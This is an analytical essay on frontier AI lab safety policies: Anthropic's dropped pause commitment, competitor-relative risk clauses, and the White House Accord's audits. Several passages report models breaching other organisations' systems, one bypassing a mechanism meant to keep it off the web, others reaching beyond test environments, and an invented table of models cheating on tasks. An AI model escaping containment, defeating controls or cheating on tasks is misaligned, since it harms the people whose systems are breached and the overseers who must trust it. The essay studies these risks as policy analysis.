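| Automate AI research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, malicious insiders and dangerous goals in the models themselves |

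For existing kinds of weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends to the whole industry. It does not say it expects to do so for new kinds of weapons or automated research, the two cases in which it recommends the most demanding security.

The company also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models already impose a high risk, it has to explain in the report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. When that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

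### The argument against a lone pause

Anthropic's case for the change has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on all developers.
2. If one developer pauses to improve safety while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public in other ways, including by influencing its rivals.
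4. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe.

The company added in February, and repeated in July, that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The first premise, that total risk depends on every lab, is plainly true when any of several labs could cause the harm. Every lab includes the one that pauses, so the premise does not count against a lone pause. The conclusion follows only if the pause makes the other labs more dangerous by enough to outweigh the danger it removes.

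Suppose the pausing lab accounts for a share s of the industry's total hazard, and its pause removes all of that. Suppose also that the hazard from all the other labs rises by a fraction g, because they race harder or lose the benefit of its safety research. The total changes from 1 to (1 − s)(1 + g), so the pause increases it only if

g > s/(1 − s)

The table's last column converts g into lost safety research, using Gan's assumption that a year of such research cuts a lab's hazard to about 36% of its previous level.

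| Pausing lab's share of the hazard | Rise in the other labs' hazard that cancels the benefit | Equivalent loss of safety research at each of them |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 50% | 4.8 months |
| One sixth | 20% | 2.1 months |
| One twentieth | 5% | 0.6 months |

A pause by one of three equally dangerous labs would thus have to make the other two much more dangerous before it increased the total danger. Anthropic's argument is more plausible for a lab that is much safer than its rivals. But the 2023 policy called for a pause only when Anthropic could not make its own models acceptably safe, and its share of the danger is less likely to be small then. A lab that uses the argument also has to estimate its share of the danger and its influence on other labs, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that its share is small and its influence is large.

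The second premise depends on who takes the lead after the pause. The fastest remaining lab will, and it need not be the least careful. If the pausing lab was ahead, its pause also delays the most advanced models by as much as its lead. That delay would usually be short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that the leading US labs are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

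A lab that stays in front can also make its rivals go faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leader can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence. If a lead does speed up everyone else, a pause by the leader would also help slow its rivals, a benefit that Anthropic's argument leaves out.

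Amodei's best evidence for the third premise comes from recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A lab that paused for years might attract fewer recruits and have only outdated models to study. But Amodei notes that a company that is not in the lead still has some of this influence. And a short pause can increase safety research by freeing staff and compute that would have gone into the next model.

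Gan's model partly covers the second premise, because the remaining labs can change their speed when one falls behind. It leaves out the third, because a restrained lab's compute keeps doubling however far behind it falls, and its delay does not affect how safely the others work. All three labs are also equally careful, so there is no especially reckless one to take over. Without these effects, a lone slowdown lowers the risk from 75% to 57%. The model therefore shows that competition for a prize does not by itself make a lone slowdown harmful, but it does not test whether losing a careful lab's influence would.

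Anthropic has also made a weaker claim. According to Fudan University's summary of a report, the company favoured a coordinated slowdown or pause among leading labs and said that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less. This agrees with Gan's result and gives a lab a reason to seek a common rule, but no reason to think that pausing alone does harm.

Every lab can make this argument. If five labs each believe they are more careful than the rest, none will pause, even if all five would prefer a common pause. At most one of them can be right, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

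### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic has not ruled out strong safeguards that it would find too costly to adopt alone. In Appendix A of the policy, it makes three commitments that depend on what its competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
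- If it has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument for their own models, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction. It will again delay as needed.
- If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

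A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The company can reach that threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Or AI progress might become twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly the cause and the speedup seems likely to lead to still faster progress. If progress normally multiplied effective computing power by nine each year, twice the pace would multiply it by 81.

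A single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its commitment to match careful rivals. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be only a 33% chance that all five could. For the commitment to apply, Anthropic would also need strong evidence about every one of them. By contrast, one good example is enough to trigger the commitment to adopt better safeguards. If every lab made that commitment, the best affordable safeguard at any of them would tend to spread to all.

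Universal adoption would help less with the commitment to match careful rivals. If every lab waited for evidence that the others had strong safeguards, they could all keep weak ones without breaking the rule, though they could also all keep strong ones. To address this, Anthropic intends to invest in safety that outsiders can verify, which would give other labs a reason to follow, but it doesn't promise to reach the industry-wide standard first.

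None of the three commitments requires a delay when a close competitor has weaker safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers this the most likely situation and expects that Anthropic would proceed if it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better. The omission is consistent with the argument against a lone pause, which concerns the same situation, but it means that the policy requires the least of Anthropic when competition is closest.

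### Knowing which situation applies

Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. Events in autumn 2026 suggest that a lab can struggle to tell even whether it has itself reached the threshold.

The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its threshold by then. Zinner explains that the call was close, since Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations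 leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on its current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, these statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But in an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

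A rival's progress is presumably harder to judge than one's own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Redacting it for that reason is sensible for one company, and may make everyone safer if the information would have helped rivals race. But if every lab keeps such evidence secret, none can easily get the clear evidence about competitors that Anthropic's commitments require.

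If the filing meant that Anthropic would imminently have a highly capable model, the commitment for a clear leader could have applied in November. The company did not say when it expected to have such a model. Its chief executive also thinks that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to see how the company could have clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

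Anthropic's commitments were already conditional in principle, because its older policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if rivals had weaker ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, observes that version 3.0 reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and needed a reason to weaken them. For future models, it now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, the default therefore favours continuing development, whereas it used to favour caution.

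### A delay in November 2026

Nine months after rejecting a unilateral commitment to pause, Anthropic slowed down alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular security incident prompted the decision.

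Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

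The delay does not contradict the policy. In April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable, and distinguishes it from slowing down. Six weeks may be short enough for a lab to stay near the front and so avoid much of the loss of influence that Anthropic fears from a longer pause. But AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year before.

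*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. One day's share price is weak evidence of what a year-long pause would cost, but it counts against the idea that any lab that slows down alone will quickly lose the money it needs for research. The effect on total risk depends on what other labs do during the six weeks.

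### Karnofsky, GovAI and Mowshowitz

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, agrees that dropping the implied commitment to pause was its biggest change. Williams and Freund report that he considers strong enough regulation unlikely and emphasises how much effort even the ASL-3 safeguards took. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky wanted the policy to push Anthropic to reduce risks, to test practices that others might use, and to build agreement about the dangers, and he believes the new version still serves these goals. He even sees an advantage in risk reports being unable to block a release, because their writers have less reason to play down what they find.

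The last point addresses a weakness of the older policy, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a pause. The November filing is some evidence that the change worked as intended, since the company announced that it had met a threshold whose consequences it could accept. But a warning also protects people less when it doesn't require anyone to stop.

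Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to the new policy. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, partly because breaking an explicit promise would have damaged its reputation. A real pause would also have been a sacrifice that signaled the company took the danger seriously, and it might have led others to act. They add that Anthropic could have made more promises without waiting for its rivals to do the same. For example, it could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals or to board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

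On balance, they came to view the change more favourably. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep its commitment and pause, which in its own view would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the commitment but use the exception for weaker rivals, which would tempt it to understate the risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and report more openly on its risks. They preferred the third option, though they noted that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. Their final verdict would depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react.

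They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In September, Amodei called for slower improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, he proposed a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

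Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He thinks the new policy contains no real commitments, because the company can change the text at any time and judges the strength of its own safety arguments. He argues that a lab that badly wants to release a model can always produce an argument it finds convincing. Under the older safety levels, Anthropic at least had to do what it had agreed or admit that it had not.

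Williams and Freund accept part of this charge. They say that the older commitment was always conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe it was binding and failed to correct them. The damage to Anthropic's credibility also matters for the argument about lone restraint, because in several of the AI race models discussed earlier, one lab's caution makes its rivals more careful only if they believe it will last. A company that has revised one commitment will find it harder to convince them that it will keep the next.

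Mowshowitz also worried that, without a commitment, Anthropic might no longer even consider a pause or be prepared to carry one out. The November delay counts against that worry but does not answer his main objection, since Anthropic chose its timing and length itself and nothing in the policy clearly obliged the company to act.

### Other companies' frameworks

By the time Anthropic rewrote its policy, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on its own. Williams and Freund hoped these companies would copy the risk reports and roadmaps, but feared they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, particularly on pausing. Mowshowitz expected commitments to weaken.

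It is unclear whether either prediction has come true. Laws in California and New York, along with the European Union's code of practice, have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks, so the companies they cover cannot simply abandon theirs. These rules also make Anthropic's influence harder to measure, because a company that rewrites its framework in 2026 may be responding to the new rules rather than to Anthropic. The clearest evidence of imitation is still that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own frameworks after Anthropic published its first one.

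## Lowering safeguards because a rival has weaker ones

Some of these frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. The argument is that if a dangerous capability is already on the market with little protection, another model with the same capability adds little marginal risk compared with the rival's model, so strong safeguards on it achieve little. But even when each company's decision adds little risk, all the decisions together can add a significant amount. For some kinds of harm, one company's decision is enough to add significant risk.

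By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), found that at least six of them referred to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of these references are ambiguous. Amazon, for example, asks whether a model helps attackers materially more than existing tools such as internet search, and those tools may or may not include rivals' models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why a rival's conduct might justify lowering their own safeguards, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

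### The clauses of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*. The company must first rigorously confirm that another developer has a model with "high" or "critical" capability and no comparable safeguards. A high capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a critical one creates a meaningful risk of a new route. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

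Another passage has none of these conditions. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

The clause was probably still in force in autumn 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting it by August. OpenAI was still working on a framework for its newest training practices when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September.

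The February 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* made Google DeepMind's adoption of some safeguards depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025, but it still takes rivals into account in version 3.1 (2026), the newest it listed in late July. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers that releasing its own model probably adds little misuse risk. It may also accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends, provided that this matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. OpenAI, by contrast, has to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's.

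Google limits the comparison in two ways. It does not list rivals' models among the factors for deciding how to deploy a model that might act against its developers' intentions. It also judges whether a model has reached a misuse threshold by comparison with a world without generative AI. So a rival's release can affect which safeguards Google considers sufficient, but not whether a Google model counts as dangerous.

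Meta originally defined danger partly by comparison with other models. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would have met the definition, just as neither of Parfit's two shooters made a difference to whether the man died.

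Meta replaced most of this test in April 2026, when it announced a new framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model needs extra safeguards if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. The older wording remains only in part of the definition of critical risk. Meta decides which outcomes the framework should cover by asking whether people could already cause them without general-purpose AI, so rivals' models do not raise that baseline. Meta still evaluates comparable models from other developers, which helps it anticipate risks and put its own results in context.

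No company appears to have announced that it lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. The lack of an announcement is some evidence that OpenAI has not done so, because it promised to acknowledge any such change. It is weaker evidence about Google, which can consider a rival's model as part of a routine risk assessment.

OpenAI's most visible recent changes tightened its safeguards. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes pausing some training for two weeks, keeping the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and expanding its monitoring. In September, OpenAI said it had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen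 protections.

### The case for comparing with rivals

Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's model, a company that keeps a costly safeguard against them may fall behind its rivals without protecting anyone. It could instead put the money and staff into a safeguard that does protect people.

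Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and companies have little data to estimate their probability from. An explicit clause may also help companies be honest, because a company under competitive pressure can admit that it is weakening a safeguard instead of understating what its model can do.

Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general and point to precedents outside AI, such as a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that rule requires newcomers to meet the current standard, whereas the AI clauses let a company lower its safeguards towards a rival's. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

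### Attackers who can switch models

Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and two companies have equally capable models. If one company lowers its safeguards to the other's level, the risk of misuse stays the same only under three conditions, according to Williams and colleagues:

- Attackers know about the rival's model and its weaker safeguards.
- They can switch to it with little effort.
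- They gain nothing from using both models together.

Any of these conditions may not hold. Developers don't always publish what their models can do, so an attacker may try the best-known one. A model with open weights may need hardware and skills that the attacker lacks. Williams and colleagues think a second model would probably help an attacker, because models with different strengths may be more useful in combination.

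When all three conditions hold, misuse is a weakest-link problem. Every attacker uses the model with the weakest safeguards, and stronger safeguards elsewhere stop nobody. But the conclusion changes quickly if some attackers do not switch. Let a be the share who would get help from the rival's model anyway, and suppose the rest try only the careful company's model, which stops a share b of them. The share of all attackers who get help is

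a + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The table uses invented figures. The careful company's safeguards initially stop 90% of the attackers who try its model. The company then either weakens its safeguards so that they stop 50% or removes them entirely.

| Attackers who would use the rival's model | Rise in attackers helped if safeguards stop 50% | Rise if the company removes them |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
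| 90% | 4% | 10% |
| 70% | 16% | 37% |

If 99% of attackers would use the rival's model, the company is right that its safeguards hardly matter. If 70% would, removing the safeguards increases successful requests by more than a third. Partial weakening does less damage, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival. But companies have not said how large an increase they would consider meaningful, and they would need good evidence about attackers' habits to know which row of the table applies.

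### Harms that add up

Accidents can happen without an attacker choosing a model to misuse. A chatbot may give dangerous medical advice or worsen a user's mental illness, and such harms become more numerous as more people use a poorly protected system. A rival's weaker safeguards do not protect this company's users from them.

Suppose two companies each have 100 million users. Each year, a model with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in a million, and a model with strong safeguards harms one in ten million. If one company has strong safeguards and the other has weak ones, their models harm 110 people a year. If the first company lowers its safeguards to match its rival's, the number rises 82% to 200, even though the rival has changed nothing.

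Loss of control is similar, because each additional system adds to the risk. If one system has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second independent system with the same chance raises the probability that at least one escapes to 1.99%. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped systems might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies.

OpenAI's monitoring belongs mostly in this category, since it looks for unauthorized access, destructive behaviour and attempts by models to defeat safeguards. If a lab's own unreleased model breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the harm adds to whatever rivals' models cause. The cost of monitoring is therefore a poor reason to match a rival's weaker safeguards.

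A system can also look safer in comparison with its rivals simply because the industry is more dangerous. Suppose a company's system has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all other companies' systems together carry a 10% risk, the new system adds 4.5 percentage points, a 45% increase in the total. If they carry an 80% risk, it adds only one point, an increase of about 1%, because another system would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway. A rule that allowed any system that raised the total risk by less than 5% in relative terms would block this one in the safer industry and allow it in the more dangerous one.

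### Judging a rival's safeguards from outside

To use one of these clauses, a company needs to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Companies find this hard to determine even for their own models, as Anthropic's difficulties with its thresholds showed.

Outsiders can see whether a model refuses a request, but they may not see how the developer monitors accounts or filters training data. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards has an unjustified reason to lower its own safeguards, and competitive pressure makes both mistakes more tempting.

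The more rivals a company has, the more likely it is to misjudge at least one of them. Suppose a company has five rivals that all protect their models well, and a 10% chance of wrongly judging each one to be careless. If these errors are independent, the company has a 41% chance of making at least one, and one is enough to trigger the clause. The company then lowers its safeguards, and its rivals may correctly see that it has become less careful and lower their own. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the situation rigorously should reduce this danger, though OpenAI has not explained how it would confirm it.

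### Small increases in risk

Even if every company judges its own effect correctly, the industry can become much more dangerous. Suppose six companies take turns weakening a safeguard, and each accepts a change that raises the industry's current total risk by 5%. Total risk rises by 34% after one round (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34) and by 80% after two (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). Each company can truthfully say that none of its changes added more than 5%, but inferring that all the changes together added little would be a fallacy of composition.

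The outcome depends on which changes the 5% limit covers and which total it refers to.

| What may add at most 5% | Total increase after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each change, relative to the current total | 34% | 80% |
| Each change, relative to the original total | 30% | 60% |
| All of one company's changes, relative to the original total | 30% | 30% |
| All companies' changes, relative to the original total | 5% | 5% |

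Compounding accounts for only a small part of the increase. Most of it comes from giving every company its own allowance and renewing it for each change. Companies can also get around a limit on single changes by taking smaller steps, since about thirty increases of 1% have the same effect as six of 5%. The total increase stays within 5% only if one limit covers all the companies' changes together. That requires a common rule, because the first company to use the allowance leaves nothing for the others.

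Williams and colleagues call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that common practices might help. One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Williams and colleagues give the example of comparing a new model with those available in 2023, and cite the Forum and Alaga and Chen's 2025 paper, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, for this approach.

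With a fixed baseline, the companies in the example would see an increase of 80% after two rounds, not just the latest 5%. But a fixed baseline doesn't show whether one company's restraint would protect anyone, which is the question the competitor clauses address. A company therefore needs two measurements if it wants to know both how dangerous the industry has become and how much it can do about it.

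Safety standards can also fall suddenly if each company compares itself with its least careful rival, because a single company that abandons its safeguards then gives all the others a reason to weaken theirs. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after the company published it. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits the fall. If every company made and kept that promise, safeguards could approach the level of the least careful firm but not reach it. They could fall further only if that firm weakened its own again or a less careful competitor appeared. Google's rule on protection against theft is looser because it lets a company match the others.

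Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI permits companies to use open models as a baseline when deciding how strongly to protect a model against security risks such as theft. It is less clear whether companies may also use rivals as a baseline for safety measures, such as those that stop a model from giving dangerous help. It makes sense to treat the two differently, because thieves gain little by stealing a model if they can download an equally capable one, but a freely available model does not prevent accidents among another company's users.

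### Responsibility when others are careless

Most people would reject this reasoning from a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses. If the laboratory's poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory does not excuse it. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity researchers do sometimes reason this way, since one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so somebody other than the laboratories has agreed to accept the baseline risk.

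There are also few frontier developers, so no company's share of the danger is likely to be negligible. If ten similar companies together create a small but unacceptable chance of a catastrophe, each contributes about a tenth of that chance, which may still be far too much.

The law does not always excuse a company because others would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If none of the mines protects its workers, each can argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing. Some courts would still hold every mine liable. By Parfit's definition, the smallest group that could have saved the worker is four mines, because exposure at just one would not have caused the cancer.

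A similar argument might succeed against AI companies when several models contribute to harming one person, for example by generating sexual images of them without consent. Williams and colleagues raise this as a real risk for companies but do not attempt a full legal analysis. They add that a company may be in a particularly weak position if it recognised a danger, introduced a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor, since it could hardly claim the harm was unforeseeable.

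## Auditing companies one by one: the White House Accord

A company has less excuse for copying a careless rival if both have to pass an audit. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to letting outsiders check their safety controls. The industry could be unsafe even if every company passed an honest audit, because what is true of each member of a group may not be true of the group as a whole.

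### What the companies signed

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here does not mean systems smarter than people. It is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The document is about a page long, plus signatures. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of the text, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls:

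- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
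- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the response.

The wording about hacking followed a series of incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the six companies already had several of the Accord's practices in place. But such controls can fail, as when the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. An outside auditor might find this kind of weakness in advance.

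The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose one company designs its monitoring to catch 99% of dangerous behaviour and another aims for 80%. Both companies pass if their systems perform as designed. A pass is therefore evidence that a company is safe only if its plan was good enough.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, while the signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) considers the Accord in many ways a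 positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Trump said the White House was considering a ten-person safety committee. But by early December, the signatories did not appear to have published a common audit standard or the results of any audit under the Accord.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not specify who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the same promise even if one's audit was much less rigorous than the other's. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the omission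 by reading the Accord.

Companies also don't have to publish the results, as Gan notes, so they could hire several auditors and show only the most favourable report. Suppose each auditor misses a dangerous model one time in twenty, and their errors are independent. A company that hires three auditors then has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting at least one pass for a dangerous model.

The Accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, although many of the executives at the meeting had called for a slowdown, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026). In Gan's model, the Accord does not slow the race.

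### Developers outside the Accord

Microsoft and Amazon have published safety frameworks but are not among the Accord's six signatories. The French company Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have not signed either. Five of the signatories are among the companies best known for building frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly makes chips.

Some developers outside the Accord are not far behind. By the estimates mentioned earlier, Chinese models trail American ones by three months to a year, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has already completed AISI's simulated network attack. The Accord may cover the most capable models at any given time, but developers outside it will probably have similar ones within a year.

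A wider agreement does not look close. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal in the same week as the Accord.

How much this gap matters depends on the harm. Audits of the signatories do little to stop attackers who can switch to a non-signatory's model, but they can still prevent accidents at the signatories.

Even for accidents, it matters which companies sign. In the earlier example of six labs, industry risk falls much further if the riskiest lab halves its risk than if the other five all halve theirs. A voluntary agreement could easily attract only the five safer labs, because companies that are already careful would have to change less and so have less reason to refuse.

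### One good test and forty dangerous models

Suppose every developer joins and every auditor is competent. An audit that misses a dangerous model only one time in twenty sounds reliable. But if auditors examine forty dangerous models and their errors are independent, the chance that they miss at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

On average, two of the forty get through. The chance is lower if fewer of the audited models are dangerous or if the test is better. The last column of the table shows the results when each model has to pass two independent tests.

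| Dangerous models examined | Test misses one in twenty | Test misses one in a hundred | Two independent tests, each missing one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 5% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% | 10% |

An audit can justify trusting any one model that passes without justifying trust in all of them together. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the audit misses one in twenty dangerous models but never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has only a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, so a customer could reasonably use it. But among forty models that pass, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 20%. If one dangerous model is enough for a catastrophe, an industry in which every model has passed may still be unacceptably risky.

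To keep the chance of missing any of forty dangerous models down to 5%, a single test could miss only about one in 780. Adding a second test is probably easier than making one test that accurate, and the Accord's internal team and external auditor could each run one. This works only if the two tests tend to miss different models. Requiring models to pass both tests also means that more safe models fail. If each test wrongly fails 5% of safe models, independently of the other, almost 10% of safe models fail at least one.

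Some auditors are starting to test more often. Desai describes a service that includes new technical tests of AI agents every quarter. It is run jointly by the accountants' association AICPA and AIUC, a startup that publishes a standard for auditing AI systems. Quarterly tests can catch problems that appear after a system or its surroundings change, but repeating the same test on an unchanged system would mostly repeat the test's mistakes.

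### Differences between companies that pass

Companies that all pass their audits may still differ enormously. Suppose four developers pass, and testers then measure how often five of their models cheat on assigned tasks. The rates in the table are invented.

| Model | Developer | Tasks on which it cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A | First | 1% |
| B | Second | 4% |
| C | Third | 8% |
| D | Fourth | 50% |
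| E | Third | 60% |

Models C and E come from the same company, but E cheats more than seven times as often as C, so we would learn little about either model from a verdict on the whole company. Inferring that each model is safe because the company passed would be a fallacy of division.

The best lab's score is also a poor guide to what users encounter. Suppose people run 90% of their tasks on model A and 10% on model E. The average cheating rate is then 6.9%, almost seven times A's rate, and about 87% of the cheating comes from E. The same arithmetic applies to any failure whose rate varies this much between models.

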